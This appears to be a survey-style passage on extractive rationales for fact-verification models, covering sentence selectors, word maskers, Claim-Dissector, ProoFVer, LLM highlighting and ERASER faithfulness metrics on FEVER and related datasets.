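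Supervision can raise a selector's agreement with the human marks and also make it easier to mislead. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, supervision raised agreement from an F1 of 36.9 to 50.6 on the ordinary documents. But when the misleading sentence was at the start of the document, the supervised selector picked it for 88% of the claims, compared with 56% for the unsupervised one. The planted sentence lowered the supervised model's accuracy by 8.8 points and the unsupervised model's by 5.2. The supervised selector may have learned to pick sentences that resemble the claim, since marked sentences tend to resemble it and the planted ones did too.

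Glockner and colleagues found a different problem on MultiRC, using a version of their model that could choose two sentences. With supervision, it sometimes chose the same sentence as the unsupervised model and added another. When the answer was "true", the shared sentence alone led to the same answer in 96.8% of these cases, while the added sentence alone did so in only 51.3%. They suggest that supervision can make a model select sentences that satisfy the training objective but don't help it reach the answer, which makes its rationales somewhat less faithful. This supports their preference for unsupervised rationales, although the evidence comes from one dataset and from a model that combines sentences poorly.

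### Faithful down to the sentence

DeYoung and colleagues call select-then-predict models inherently faithful, so they report only how well the models' selections agree with people's. Yeo and colleagues leave out faithfulness measures for the same reason. Glockner and colleagues' model is faithful in a narrow sense, because the other sentences contribute nothing to the selected sentence's scores. However, one of those sentences would have been selected instead if it had scored higher.

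The guarantee doesn't extend to the individual words in a sentence. Si, Zhu and Zhou (2023) object in *Consistent Multi-Granular Rationale Extraction for Explainable Multi-hop Fact Verification* that whole sentences are too coarse because they contain words irrelevant to the claim. In one of their examples, the highlighted sentence places a wetland system on the coast of the Gulf of Carpentaria, which matters to the claim, but it also gives the wetland's area of 994 square kilometres. The guarantee also doesn't rule out a verdict based on the claim alone, because the claim is part of every pair.

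The unsupervised model could select the claim-only candidate whenever it had no use for the evidence, but it rarely did. Glockner and colleagues take this as a sign that the extra context helps at least partly, but the sign is weak. A pair with an irrelevant sentence contains everything in the claim-only candidate, so it can score as high or slightly higher by accident, and the model would then highlight a sentence that made no difference.

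A better check is the symmetric FEVER test, the set of rewritten pairs that Schuster and colleagues used to expose claim-only shortcuts. One original claim says that Stanley Williams stayed in Cuba his whole life, and it is refuted by evidence linking him to a Los Angeles street gang. Schuster and colleagues wrote a new claim that Williams moved from Cuba to California at 15, and new evidence that he was born in Havana and never left the country. The new evidence refutes the new claim but supports the original one, and the original evidence supports the new claim. Each original pair therefore produces three new ones, so 239 original pairs gave 956 in total.

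Glockner and colleagues tested their models on 717 pairs, which is the number without the originals:

| | Macro-F1 on ordinary FEVER | Macro-F1 on the symmetric test |
|---|---|---|
| BERT on the whole document | 90.2 | 64.5 |
| One sentence, unsupervised | 90.1 | 65.1 |
| One sentence, supervised | 90.7 | 67.8 |

Choosing a sentence first gave almost no protection against the shortcut. The supervised model's small lead is within the variation between its training runs.

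A score of 65 is still well above what the claim alone would give. A verifier that ignored the evidence but got every original pair right would get only a third of the new pairs right, because each original claim reappears with the opposite verdict and each new claim appears once with each verdict. The evidence must therefore have changed many of the verdicts, but far fewer than it should have.

The scores of the unselected sentences also raise doubts. Glockner and colleagues put all the confidences on a common scale from lowest to highest. In the supervised model, most unselected sentences were close to the bottom and most selected ones close to the top. In the unsupervised model, many unselected sentences were also close to the top. Glockner and colleagues suggest that the selected sentence may not have been essential to these verdicts. If several sentences in a document lead to the same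 verdict with nearly the same confidence, the model may be responding to the claim, which is paired with every sentence.

Some of the high scores have a less troubling explanation. The divorce sentence deserves a high score even when the model selects the count sentence. Scores from all documents also share one scale, so a high score for an unselected sentence doesn't prove that it was nearly selected in its own document. The comparison with the supervised model is inconclusive too, because that model's training lowered the scores of all unmarked sentences, including valid ones.

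### The cost of reading one sentence at a time

A model that reads each sentence alone can't use the text around it. If the page also described the marriages of Crawford's mother in a sentence that began with "Her", as the divorce sentence does, the model couldn't tell the two women apart. Glockner and colleagues accept this limitation because faithfulness is guaranteed only if the model reads each sentence without the rest of the text. They warn that the limitation could make the model easier to attack and recommend that users always see the highlighted sentence in context.

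Some claims also need several sentences together. Si and colleagues give the example of a claim that an unnamed organism and *Panax* are both plant genera, and that the gulf named after the organism is part of a certain wetland system. Checking this claim takes three sentences from three Wikipedia pages, and none of them is nearly enough on its own.

Glockner and colleagues built a version of their model that could choose two sentences. Processing every ordered pair from a twelve-sentence document would mean running BERT 132 times per claim, which needs too much memory during training. Instead, they had BERT process each sentence separately and then merged the results. On FEVER, sentence F1 rose to 83.8 without supervision, but the model chose two sentences in at most 1.3% of cases, so the gain can't have come from combining evidence.

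On MultiRC, where every question needs at least two sentences, the unsupervised one-sentence model reached 66.8% accuracy, close to the 67.7% of BERT on the whole document. Its sentence F1 was only 21.4, and in one of the three training runs it chose no marked sentences, much like Lei and colleagues' design on FEVER. The near-equal accuracy suggests that BERT wasn't combining sentences either, and Glockner and colleagues conclude that high scores on this dataset don't prove that a model can combine sentences.

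The method fails when a document contains evidence for both sides. On film reviews, the unsupervised model's accuracy was 60.6%, compared with 90.1% for BERT on the whole review. One negative review, for example, praises the actors and a subplot for several sentences before concluding that the film fails. Because the whole review is labelled negative, the model must learn either to treat praise as criticism or to give plainly positive sentences less confident scores. Both make it worse at recognising positive reviews. On the development set, it identified 93% of the negative reviews but only 32% of the positive ones. Supervision raised accuracy to 85.8% because the marks showed which sentences expressed the overall opinion.

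When a model bases its verdict only on the highest-scoring sentence, a sentence that supports the claim produces the same highlight and the same confidence whether the rest of the document agrees with it or contains a refutation that scored slightly lower. According to Glockner and colleagues, FEVER avoids this problem because each document contains evidence for or against a claim but not both. Fact-checkers working with news reports or conflicting studies can't assume the same. Later verifiers such as Claim-Dissector rank the sentences instead of basing the verdict on one.

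## Do words highlighted without supervision match the words people marked?

The highlighted words only partly match the words people marked. Models that never trained on marked words highlight many of the words people choose, and they do better than simple rules such as highlighting every word the evidence shares with the claim. The best result is an F1 of 77, compared with 85 for a human annotator. The researchers tuned their method on the same 94 claims they used to test it, and the score measures only plausibility, which is how closely the highlights agree with people's, not whether the model relied on them.

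Words are also harder to match than sentences. In "Crawford married four times", one reader might mark "four", another "four times" and a third "married four times".

### Hiding words until the verdict changes

A masker looks for the evidence words that a trained verifier's verdict depends on. Shah, Schuster and Barzilay (2019) developed the method in *Automatic Fact-Guided Sentence Modification* to update outdated Wikipedia sentences automatically, which meant first deleting whatever contradicted the new fact and keeping the rest. They had no data showing which words to delete, so they used a verifier. If hiding some words changes its verdict from supported or refuted to NEI, those words probably contained the information that settled the claim.

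The masker should hide as few words as it can:

minimise Σᵢ mᵢ, subject to: verdict on the masked evidence = NEI

Here mᵢ is 1 if the masker hides word i and 0 if it doesn't. Trying every combination is impractical, since a sentence of 25 words has more than 33 million. Gradient training can't enforce a strict condition either, so Shah and colleagues turned the condition into a cost:

loss = −log p(NEI) + (λ / n) × Σᵢ mᵢ

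The first term is small when the verifier gives NEI a high probability on the masked evidence. The second grows with the share of the n words that the masker hides, and λ sets its weight. Training changes the masker but not the verifier, which could otherwise lower the loss by predicting NEI for every input.

The table applies this loss to the count sentence, with invented probabilities and λ = 0.4.

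| Hidden words | p(NEI) | −log p(NEI) | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.00 | 3.91 |
| "married" | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| "four" | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| "four times" | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| The whole sentence | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Hiding "four" has the lowest loss. Without the penalty, hiding the whole sentence would have the lowest loss, and the highlight would be useless. But the loss from hiding "married" is close to the loss from hiding "four", because a reader who can't see "married" doesn't know what Crawford did four times. Several small masks can remove the information that settles a claim, and the objective doesn't favour the one people would choose.

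Shah and colleagues trained their maskers on FEVER. For 151 claim-evidence pairs, they also marked by hand the fewest words that had to be hidden to make the evidence neutral. Some of the maskers were also trained to imitate phrases found by a search. For 38% of the supported and refuted training pairs, the search had found a single phrase of two to ten words that was enough to produce NEI when hidden.

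| Phrase hints | λ | NEI verdicts after masking | Words hidden | F1 against human marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.5 | 5.1% | 0% | 0.0 |
| Yes | 0.4 | 80.0% | 26.3% | 39.9 |
| Yes | 0 | 80.0% | 37.1% | 35.5 |
| No | 0.4 | 87.8% | 25.0% | 37.6 |
| No | 0.3 | 5.1% | 0% | 0.0 |
| No | 0.2 | 90.1% | 35.0% | 34.8 |
| No | 0 | 91.6% | 100% | 17.1 |

With no hints and no penalty, the masker hid everything, as expected from the loss. With a penalty of 0.3, it hid nothing, which is more surprising because maskers with heavier and lighter penalties both worked. Shah and colleagues call this kind of training unstable, and the phrase hints helped to stabilize it.

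At its best setting, the masker hid 75.1% of the words that people had marked, but only 27.2% of all the words it hid had been marked.

### Hints from Wikipedia edits

Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, found a better source of hints in Wikipedia edits. Their dataset, VitaminC, pairs sentences from before and after an edit. Annotators reviewed about 305,000 edited sentences and found that 107,056 of the edits had changed a fact. They then wrote claims that were true according to one version and false or unsettled according to the other. For instance, one edit raised the number of confirmed coronavirus cases in Germany from 349 to 444, and the claim says there have been more than 400. Only the number differs between the two versions, so whether the claim is true must depend on it.

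VitaminC also has 163,180 pairs based on FEVER claims, for which annotators invented the edits themselves.

Schuster and colleagues trained one masker with the loss above. For a second, they added a term that rewarded it for hiding the words that the edit had deleted or replaced, apart from very common words. They compared both maskers with human marks on 300 examples, half from real edits and half from invented ones:

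| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised | 31.11 | 46.64 | 37.33 |
| With hints from edits | 36.92 | 66.03 | 47.36 |

The second masker had some supervision because it learned from corrections that Wikipedia editors made to articles. The editors weren't trying to explain verdicts, and nobody had marked evidence words for the masker to learn from.

With the hints, the masker's F1 for predicting which words an edit had changed rose 28 points, from 31.23 to 59.11, while its F1 for matching the human marks rose only 10 points. One reason may be that edits often change details that the claim doesn't concern. For example, an edit to a sentence about the Toyota Prius changed the number sold, the car's share of the company's sales, the company's total sales and the month of the figures. The claims written for that edit concern only the first two, so a masker that had learned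 to predict the whole edit would hide too much.

Both maskers hide words until the model no longer gives the same verdict. Si and colleagues instead learn masks that keep the smallest part of the evidence that preserves the verdict.

### A verdict made of word scores

Claim-Dissector computes its verdict from scores for individual words, so it needs no masker to highlight them. Fajcik, Motlicek and Smrz (2022) trained it on FEVER's verdicts and the sentences people had marked as evidence, so only its word highlights are unsupervised.

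The model reads the claim with about 35 blocks of Wikipedia text, which together contain some 240 sentences. It gives every word w in a sentence three scores M(w, y), one for each label y: supports, refutes or irrelevant. A softmax then turns all the scores in the sentence into probabilities:

P(w, y) = exp M(w, y) / Σ exp M(w′, y′)

The sum in the denominator covers every word in the sentence and every label. Adding up P(w, y) over the words gives the probability of each label for the whole sentence, and the sentence's relevance is the probability that it either supports or refutes the claim.

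Suppose that in "Crawford married four times", the model gives "four" a support score of 3.37 and sets the other eleven scores to 0. The exponential of 3.37 is about 29 and that of 0 is 1, so the denominator is 29 + 11 = 40. The word "four" then has a support probability of 29/40, or 0.725, and each of the other eleven combinations has 0.025. Summed over the four words, the probability that the sentence supports the claim is 0.80, that it refutes the claim is 0.10, and that it is irrelevant is 0.10, so its relevance is 0.90.

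The verdict is a weighted average over all the sentences:

P(verdict = y) = Σₛ Cₛ Pₛ(y) / Σₛ Cₛ

The weight Cₛ is the sentence's denominator, which is 40 for the count sentence. If the only other sentence were the one about 1974, with a weight of 5 and probabilities of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80, the probability of "supported" would be (40 × 0.80 + 5 × 0.10) / 45, or about 0.72. So a sentence that is almost certainly irrelevant can have little effect on the verdict if its weight is small.

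The weights also separate a sentence's relevance from its contribution to the verdict. For the claim that the book *American Sniper* is about a sniper with 170 officially confirmed kills, the model gave the largest weights to sentences with the number of kills, even though another sentence had a higher relevance score. To test whether people agreed with the weights, Fajcik and colleagues showed five annotators pairs of sentences for 100 claims that the model had judged correctly. In each pair, one sentence had the largest weight and the other had a relevance score at least as high. In 73% of cases, three or more annotators preferred the sentence with the largest weight.

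### Why the scores settle on a few words

Fajcik and colleagues added an L2 penalty, proportional to the sum of the squared scores, to keep the model from spreading its support evenly over a sentence.

In the Crawford example, the exponentials of the four support scores added up to 32. One high score can produce this total with a penalty of 3.37², or about 11.3. If the scores were equal, each word would need an exponential of 8, which means a score of 2.08. The penalty would then be 2.08², or 4.32, for each word and 17.3 for all four. Exponentials grow much faster than squares, so when a sentence needs a high total, the penalty is lower for one large score than for several medium ones.

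The strength of the penalty needs careful tuning. The setting that worked for the smaller version of Claim-Dissector left the larger one with no useful word highlights, so Fajcik and colleagues had to reduce the penalty to a quarter of that strength.

### Ninety-four claims

To compare these highlights with people's choices, Fajcik and colleagues built TLR-FEVER, a small set of FEVER claims with marked words. Four colleagues from their lab with experience in language processing saw each claim with its correct label and gold evidence sentences, and highlighted the smallest part of the text that they found important for supporting or refuting the claim. After a few examples, each annotator had a one-to-one meeting to check that they understood the instructions. Of the 100 original claims, 94 remained after the researchers dealt with errors the annotators reported.

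The score for each claim is the model's F1 against whichever of the four annotators it matched best, ignoring articles such as "the".

| Highlighted words | F1 |
|---|---|
| Every word of the gold evidence | 52 |
| Words shared with the claim | 63 |
| Masker | 71 |
| Claim-Dissector without the L2 penalty | 60 |
| Claim-Dissector | 77 |
| Human annotator | 85 |

Fajcik and colleagues call the human score a lower bound because they could compare each annotator with only three others but a model with all four, which gave the model one more chance of a good match. However, the four annotators were colleagues who had received the same personal instruction, so they probably agreed more than ordinary readers would.

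The first row, highlighting everything, is the baseline for the others. It has perfect recall, so its F1 of 52 implies a precision of about 35%, which is the share of words the annotators marked. In Shah and colleagues' test, people marked only about 9% of the words, and highlighting everything scored 17.1. Their masker scored 39.9, which was 23 points above that baseline. The masker on TLR-FEVER scored 71, which was 19 points above its baseline, so its much higher score doesn't show that it is a better masker.

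Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, avoid F1 for this reason. They point out that F1 depends on the share of words selected and doesn't correct for chance, and they use Cohen's kappa instead. Highlighting every word would give a kappa of 0 on either test.

The scores for Claim-Dissector and the masker are also somewhat optimistic. Both methods give each word a continuous score, and a word counts as highlighted if its score is above a cut-off. Fajcik and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the best F1 on the same 94 claims. They also recorded the best F1 that a model reached during training, although agreement with the annotators peaked and then fell as training continued. Both choices relied on the words the annotators had marked, even though the model never learned from those words.

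The tuning affects the comparison between the two methods less, because both used a tuned cut-off. The rule that highlights words shared with the claim has no cut-off to tune, so Claim-Dissector's 14-point lead over it may be inflated.

Fajcik and colleagues report that the lead over the masker is statistically significant, but their test pools the correct and incorrect words from all the claims as if each word were an independent observation. Words in the same sentence tend to be right or wrong together, so the 94 claims provide less evidence than the number of words suggests.

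The results may not carry over to other sources either. When Fajcik and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with news articles and entered the claim that weapons were being smuggled into Estonia, the system returned "refuted". Its main evidence was an article about weapons being smuggled into Somalia.

### From blocks to sentences

The same approach can find sentences when the training data marks only larger blocks of text. Fajcik and colleagues trained a version of Claim-Dissector with labels that marked which blocks contained gold evidence, but not which sentences. They measured recall at five, the share of claims for which the five highest-ranked sentences include a complete set of gold evidence.

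| Marked evidence used in training | Recall at five | Verdict accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 91.5 | 79.5 |
| Blocks | 77.8 | 76.9 |
| Blocks, with one sampled sentence | 83.0 | 78.1 |

In the second row, a block's probability is the sum over its sentences, so the model can satisfy the training objective by spreading relevance across the block. In the third, the model samples one sentence, favouring those it gives more relevance, and uses that sentence's probability as the block's. If relevance is spread thinly, any sampled sentence will have a low probability and the loss will be high, so the model learns to concentrate relevance on a few sentences, much as the L2 penalty makes it concentrate scores on a few words.

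These recall figures are less impressive than they look, because much of the 77.8 could come from choosing the right block, which is what the model was trained to do. With 240 sentences in 35 blocks, the average block has about seven. A model that found the right block and ranked its seven sentences at random would place a single gold sentence in the top five about 71% of the time, though this figure would be lower if blocks with gold evidence are longer than average, as they may be. The rise to 83.0 is better evidence that the model can find the right sentence within a block.

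### Is the more plausible highlight the better explanation?

Fajcik and colleagues conclude that Claim-Dissector produces significantly better word rationales than the masker. This is true if "better" means closer to what people marked, but the masker's rationales may still be more faithful.

If a verifier supported the Crawford claim because of the word "times", a perfect masker would hide "times" and score zero against an annotator who marked "four". The many extra words that Shah and colleagues' masker hid may be mistakes, or the verifier's verdict may not have changed until those words were hidden.

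Fajcik and colleagues suggest a different reason for the masker's lower score. The verifier saw no sentences with missing words in training, so hiding words may degrade its performance and confidence for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Claim-Dissector avoids this problem because it computes its scores from intact text. The explanation is plausible, since a masker can lower its loss by hiding any words whose absence confuses the verifier, whether or not they matter in the full sentence. But Fajcik and colleagues did not test this explanation, for example by first training the verifier on partly hidden text. If it is correct, it counts against the masker but does not show that Claim-Dissector's highlights are faithful.

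Claim-Dissector has one advantage over methods that highlight words by attention weight. Its verdict is exactly the weighted sum of its word probabilities, so readers can inspect the arithmetic from words to verdict. But the word scores have the same weakness as attention weights, because each score already carries information from other words, including those in other sentences. The high score at "four" may therefore depend on "married", or on the divorce sentence. If someone deleted "four", the model would recompute all the other scores, and the remaining words might produce the same verdict. In Glockner and colleagues' one-sentence model, by contrast, the scores of the chosen sentence can't carry information from other sentences.

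Removing the L2 penalty lowered the word F1 from 77 to 60, below the score from simply highlighting words shared with the claim, but verdict accuracy barely changed (79.6% with the penalty and 79.7% without it). The two versions of the model highlighted noticeably different words, and they may have used the evidence differently. It seems more likely that the network can score words differently without changing how it uses the evidence, because the penalty acts on the scores and not directly on what the network reads. If so, the 17-point gain from the penalty makes the highlights more plausible to people but no more faithful to how the model reached its verdict.

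A fairer comparison would hide the same number of words from each method's highlight and measure how much the verifier's confidence fell. Fajcik and colleagues did not run one. The masker would have an advantage, since it was trained to change the verdict by hiding words.

### Highlights from a proof

Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos (2021) report a higher score than any of these in *ProoFVer*, though on an easier test and with more supervision. They trained a language model to write a short proof for each claim. Each step pairs a phrase from the claim with a phrase from the evidence and names the logical relation between them, such as equivalence or contradiction. Applying a fixed set of rules to these relations in sequence gives the verdict.

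One claim is that *No Country for Old Men* "was selected as the best of 2007 by the grave digger". The proof pairs "by the grave digger" with "National Board of Review" in the evidence, and the verdict is "refuted". The highlight includes only evidence phrases that are not equivalent to the claim phrases they are paired with, which in this case is just "National Board of Review".

The verdict depends only on the relations, so Krishna and colleagues call the proofs faithful by construction. Some of the errors show this dependence. For the claim that the television series *Psych* is neither a drama nor a comedy, the proof contained two negations. The rules treated them as cancelling out and returned "supported", although the evidence describes the series as a comedy drama. As with Claim-Dissector, the faithfulness covers only the last part of the process. A neural network that takes the claim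 and all the evidence as input chooses the relations, and the proof doesn't show why it chose them.

On 300 FEVER claims, ProoFVer's highlights matched the human rationales with an F1 of 93.28. Attention-based highlights from two other verifiers, CorefBERT and KGAT, scored 87.61 and 86.42. For these two, Krishna and colleagues tried highlighting between the top 1% and the top 50% of words by attention on each claim, and kept whichever cut-off agreed best with the human rationale. A real user wouldn't have that rationale to choose a cut-off by, so the comparison, if anything, understates ProoFVer's lead at test time.

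ProoFVer had its own advantage in training, so its word highlights are not unsupervised in the way that Claim-Dissector's are. The "human rationales" in this test are the phrases that FEVER's claim writers removed when they altered a fact from Wikipedia, not highlights by someone judging a claim. Krishna and colleagues used the same kind of records, for other claims, to build the proofs that ProoFVer learned from. When they left those records out, ProoFVer's verdict accuracy on the development set fell from 80.23% to 58.29%.

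The test is also easier than TLR-FEVER because Krishna and colleagues ignored every evidence word that also appears in the claim. The claim and the evidence usually differ in the phrase that the claim writer replaced, so this step removes many wrong answers before scoring. The high scores for attention suggest that this helps a lot. A score of 93 here and a score of 77 on TLR-FEVER therefore can't show which model is better at finding the words people would mark.

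### Asking a language model for the words

Large language models can highlight words on request, without training on marked words. Early results on FEVER were poor. In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) told five models how many words people had marked for each claim and asked them to highlight that many. GPT-4 Turbo had an F1 of 43.23, compared with 33.90 for the same number of random words. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about the same as random words, and the three open models, from the Llama and Mistral families, scored between 20.89 and 28.76.

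One example suggests how a model can do worse than chance. For the claim that the Lincoln–Douglas debates happened in Alton, Illinois, Mistral picked "Lincoln", "Douglas", "Illinois" and "debates". These words identify the topic, but the detail to check is "Alton", which Mistral left out. Highlights computed from the gradients of the same three open models scored between 30.5 and 38.0, higher than the words the models named.

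Later models came closer to people on a different task. Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová (2025), in *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?*, collected 186 Czech and Slovak claims, each with a text that supports it. Two people marked the smallest part of the text that supported each claim, and their marks matched with an average F1 of only 48. Two mid-sized open models, Qwen3 14B and DeepSeek-R1 32B, scored 56 and 55 against one of the two sets of marks. Rules based on word overlap scored below 18. Much larger models, including the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the mid-sized ones.

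This doesn't mean that the models were better than people at finding evidence. The two sets of marks came from different annotation tools, and every model agreed more with one set than with the other, so the tools may have encouraged different styles of marking. The scores also leave out cases where a model failed to copy its evidence word for word from the text. Mixtral failed most often, on 61.8% of the examples. Jarolím and colleagues warn that if the failures were mostly on difficult claims, leaving them out would raise a model's score.

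Brandl and Eberle found low agreement between the models' highlights and the words people marked, after correcting for chance. In 520 Wikipedia snippets, three people marked the words that supported or refuted 104 claims about climate change, and the average kappa among them was 0.36. Google's Gemma 3 reached 0.24 against the combined human marks, and three other small open models reached between 0.12 and 0.18. The model scores cover only the snippets that each model had classified correctly.

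Some of the disagreement comes from the claims. One claim, that the polar bear population has been growing, gives no place or period. Some of the snippets retrieved for it cover particular years, and one mentions bears without specifying polar bears. Annotators had to decide whether such a snippet was about the claim before marking any words.

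## What happens to the verdict when the highlighted text is removed or kept alone?

How much the verdict changes depends on the method that chose the highlight. In *ERASER*'s test of one FEVER classifier, removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the classifier's confidence about six times as much as removing random words did. Removing the words with the largest attention weights lowered it barely more than removing random words did. Different methods have ranked first with other classifiers and in other versions of the test.

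### Two falls in confidence

DeYoung and colleagues define the two measures as follows:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Here x is the whole input, r is the highlight, and m is the probability that the verifier gives to its original verdict, whether or not that verdict was correct. A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness, because m falls when the highlight is removed, and low sufficiency, because m falls little when only the highlight is kept. Comprehensiveness can also be negative, which means that removing the highlight made the verifier more confident in its verdict.

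Suppose the verifier gives "supported" a probability of 0.80 when it sees only the Crawford claim, 0.95 when it sees the claim and the count sentence, and 0.96 when it sees the claim and the whole document. All three probabilities are invented.

| Highlight | Confidence without it | Comprehensiveness | Confidence with only it | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count sentence | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
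| Count and divorce sentences | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Sentence about the children | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The count sentence is sufficient but not comprehensive. On its own, it gives the verifier nearly as much confidence as the whole document, but removing it changes little because the divorce sentence is still there. These measures alone can't show how much each sentence contributed to the verdict.

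Highlighting both sentences gives the best scores, but comprehensiveness is only 0.16. Removing the entire document would not lower the verifier's confidence any further, because its confidence is already 0.80 from the claim's wording alone. If its confidence from the claim alone were 0.96, every highlight, even the sentence about 1974, would have a comprehensiveness of about 0 and seemingly perfect sufficiency. Good sufficiency is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness unless comprehensiveness is good too.

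Researchers still use both measures but sometimes define them differently. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) divides comprehensiveness by the original confidence, so a fall of 0.16 counts as 0.17 when the original confidence is 0.96 and as 0.27 when it is 0.60. This difference alone may make scores from different papers impossible to compare.

### From word scores to a highlight

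Attention, gradients and LIME give every word a score, so the tester must choose how many of the top-scoring words count as the highlight. One option in *ERASER* is to take as many words as people marked on average, which for FEVER is about a fifth of the document. But a method might rank the three most important words correctly and the rest badly, and a single cut-off could hide this.

DeYoung and colleagues therefore repeat the test with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. In a FEVER document of average length, these are roughly the top 3, 16, 33, 65 and 163 words. They combine the results into a score called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

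AOPC comprehensiveness = (1/6) × Σₖ [m(x) − m(x without rₖ)], for k = 0 to 5

Here r₁ to r₅ are the five highlights, and r₀ is an empty highlight that adds nothing to the sum. AOPC sufficiency is calculated the same way, except that only the highlight is kept. The table shows how far confidence falls at each cut-off for two invented rankings of the same document.

| | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | AOPC |
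|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking A | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Ranking B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

Both rankings have all the decisive words in their top half, but Ranking A has most of them near the top and scores much better.

### What would random words score?

A ranking with no information about the model still scores above zero. Removing a random half of the Crawford document would delete "four" from the count sentence about half the time, and it would leave the rest hard to read. Some of the fall in confidence after any removal therefore comes from how much text was removed rather than which words.

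This effect is much larger on some datasets than on others. In *ERASER*, random rankings had an average sufficiency of 0.487 on e-SNLI, a dataset of short sentence pairs, but only 0.005 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about long passages. A sufficiency of 0.10 would be excellent on e-SNLI but poor on BoolQ. A method's score therefore means little without a baseline, so DeYoung and colleagues report the average of ten random rankings beside every result.

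### Attention does no better than chance on FEVER

For FEVER, DeYoung and colleagues trained a classifier that passes the text through BERT and then through an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads words in sequence. An attention layer combines the results into a single representation. The classifier had a macro-F1 of 87.0. Every row of the table uses this classifier, so the rows differ only in how the words are ranked.

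| Ranking | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Agreement with people (AUPRC, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.037 | 0.122 | 0.235 |
| Gradients | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.232 |
| LIME | 0.212 | 0.014 | 0.291 |
| Random | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.244 |

AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. To plot the curve, researchers go down the ranking one word at a time and record precision and recall at each step. A random ranking has an AUPRC about equal to the share of words that people marked.

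LIME is clearly the most faithful by these measures. Its comprehensiveness of 0.212 may look small because the score includes cut-offs at which only a few words are missing, and because the classifier can probably judge many of the claims from their wording. But LIME has an advantage in this test, since it computes its scores by removing words and observing the output. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, also point out that LIME's word scores often don't add up to the model's output. The *ERASER* result supports LIME's ranking of the words, but not the exact size of each score.

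The result for gradients is mixed. They beat the random ranking on comprehensiveness and lost to it on sufficiency.

On FEVER, attention highlights did about as well as random ones. They were 0.003 better on comprehensiveness, equal on sufficiency and slightly worse on agreement with people. DeYoung and colleagues conclude from all seven datasets that attention may give plausible but unfaithful explanations. This fits BoolQ, where attention scored 0.525 on AUPRC against 0.074 for random words, but only 0.010 on comprehensiveness. On FEVER, the attention highlights were neither plausible nor faithful.

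Even LIME's highlights had low agreement with people's. FEVER marks whole sentences as evidence, so every word in the count sentence qualifies, including "Crawford". A method that ranks "four" first and then an important word in another sentence loses precision, even if the classifier used both. The AUPRC column therefore understates how sensible a word-level highlight might look to a reader.

### Is attention an explanation?

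The *ERASER* results came in the middle of a dispute about attention. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019), who both later worked on *ERASER*, argued that if attention weights explained a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

"Attention is not Explanation" tested LSTM classifiers on ten datasets and compared attention with gradients and with the effect of leaving out one word at a time. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, much as a verifier does, the average τ between attention and gradients was between 0.36 and 0.42. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, it was about 0.1. Gradients and leaving out words generally agreed with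 each other better than either did with attention.

For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the network's representations of the words but changed the attention weights. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste". They found very different weights that emphasised "was" but left the prediction score essentially unchanged at 0.01. A reader shown the second set would get a different explanation for the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the score by a median of only 0.006.

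Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the first result but not the second. The component that computes the attention weights is trained jointly with the rest of the network, so replacing the weights by hand produces a combination that no trained model would use. Jain and Wallace also searched for new weights separately for each input, which makes them easy to find. Finding them doesn't prove the original weights wrong, because attention might provide one explanation among several.

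Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the classifiers needed attention. When they gave every word equal weight, F1 on news articles fell only from 96.4 to 96.0, so changing the weights on that dataset could hardly have affected the predictions. On hospital records of patients with and without diabetes, F1 fell from 77.5 to 70.6.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave the LSTM's attention weights to a simpler classifier that processes each word without its context. On film reviews, the classifier's F1 was 86.3 with equal weights, 88.8 with weights it learned itself and 90.5 with the LSTM's weights. To get alternative weights that a real model would produce, they trained a second LSTM to make the same predictions as the first with different attention. With those weights, the simple classifier's F1 was only 70.0. The alternative weights also did worse than the original ones on two of the other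 three datasets and about equally well on the third.

These results show that attention weights aren't arbitrary, since a different model can use them to find informative words. They don't show whether a particular verdict depended on those words. The removal test comes closer to showing this because it changes the text, whereas Jain and Wallace changed only the weights. Neither side of the dispute used FEVER, but *ERASER* did, and for its one classifier, attention did poorly at identifying the words that mattered.

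*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants faithful scores for input words would use attention instead of methods designed to produce them. This seems a better question for highlighting evidence than whether attention is an explanation. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) considered the wider debate about attention unlikely to end soon.

### When gradients beat LIME

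LIME does not always outperform gradients. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) compared nine methods on e-SNLI, film reviews and tweets. The study did not include FEVER or attention, but e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with words marked by people, has a task similar to FEVER's.

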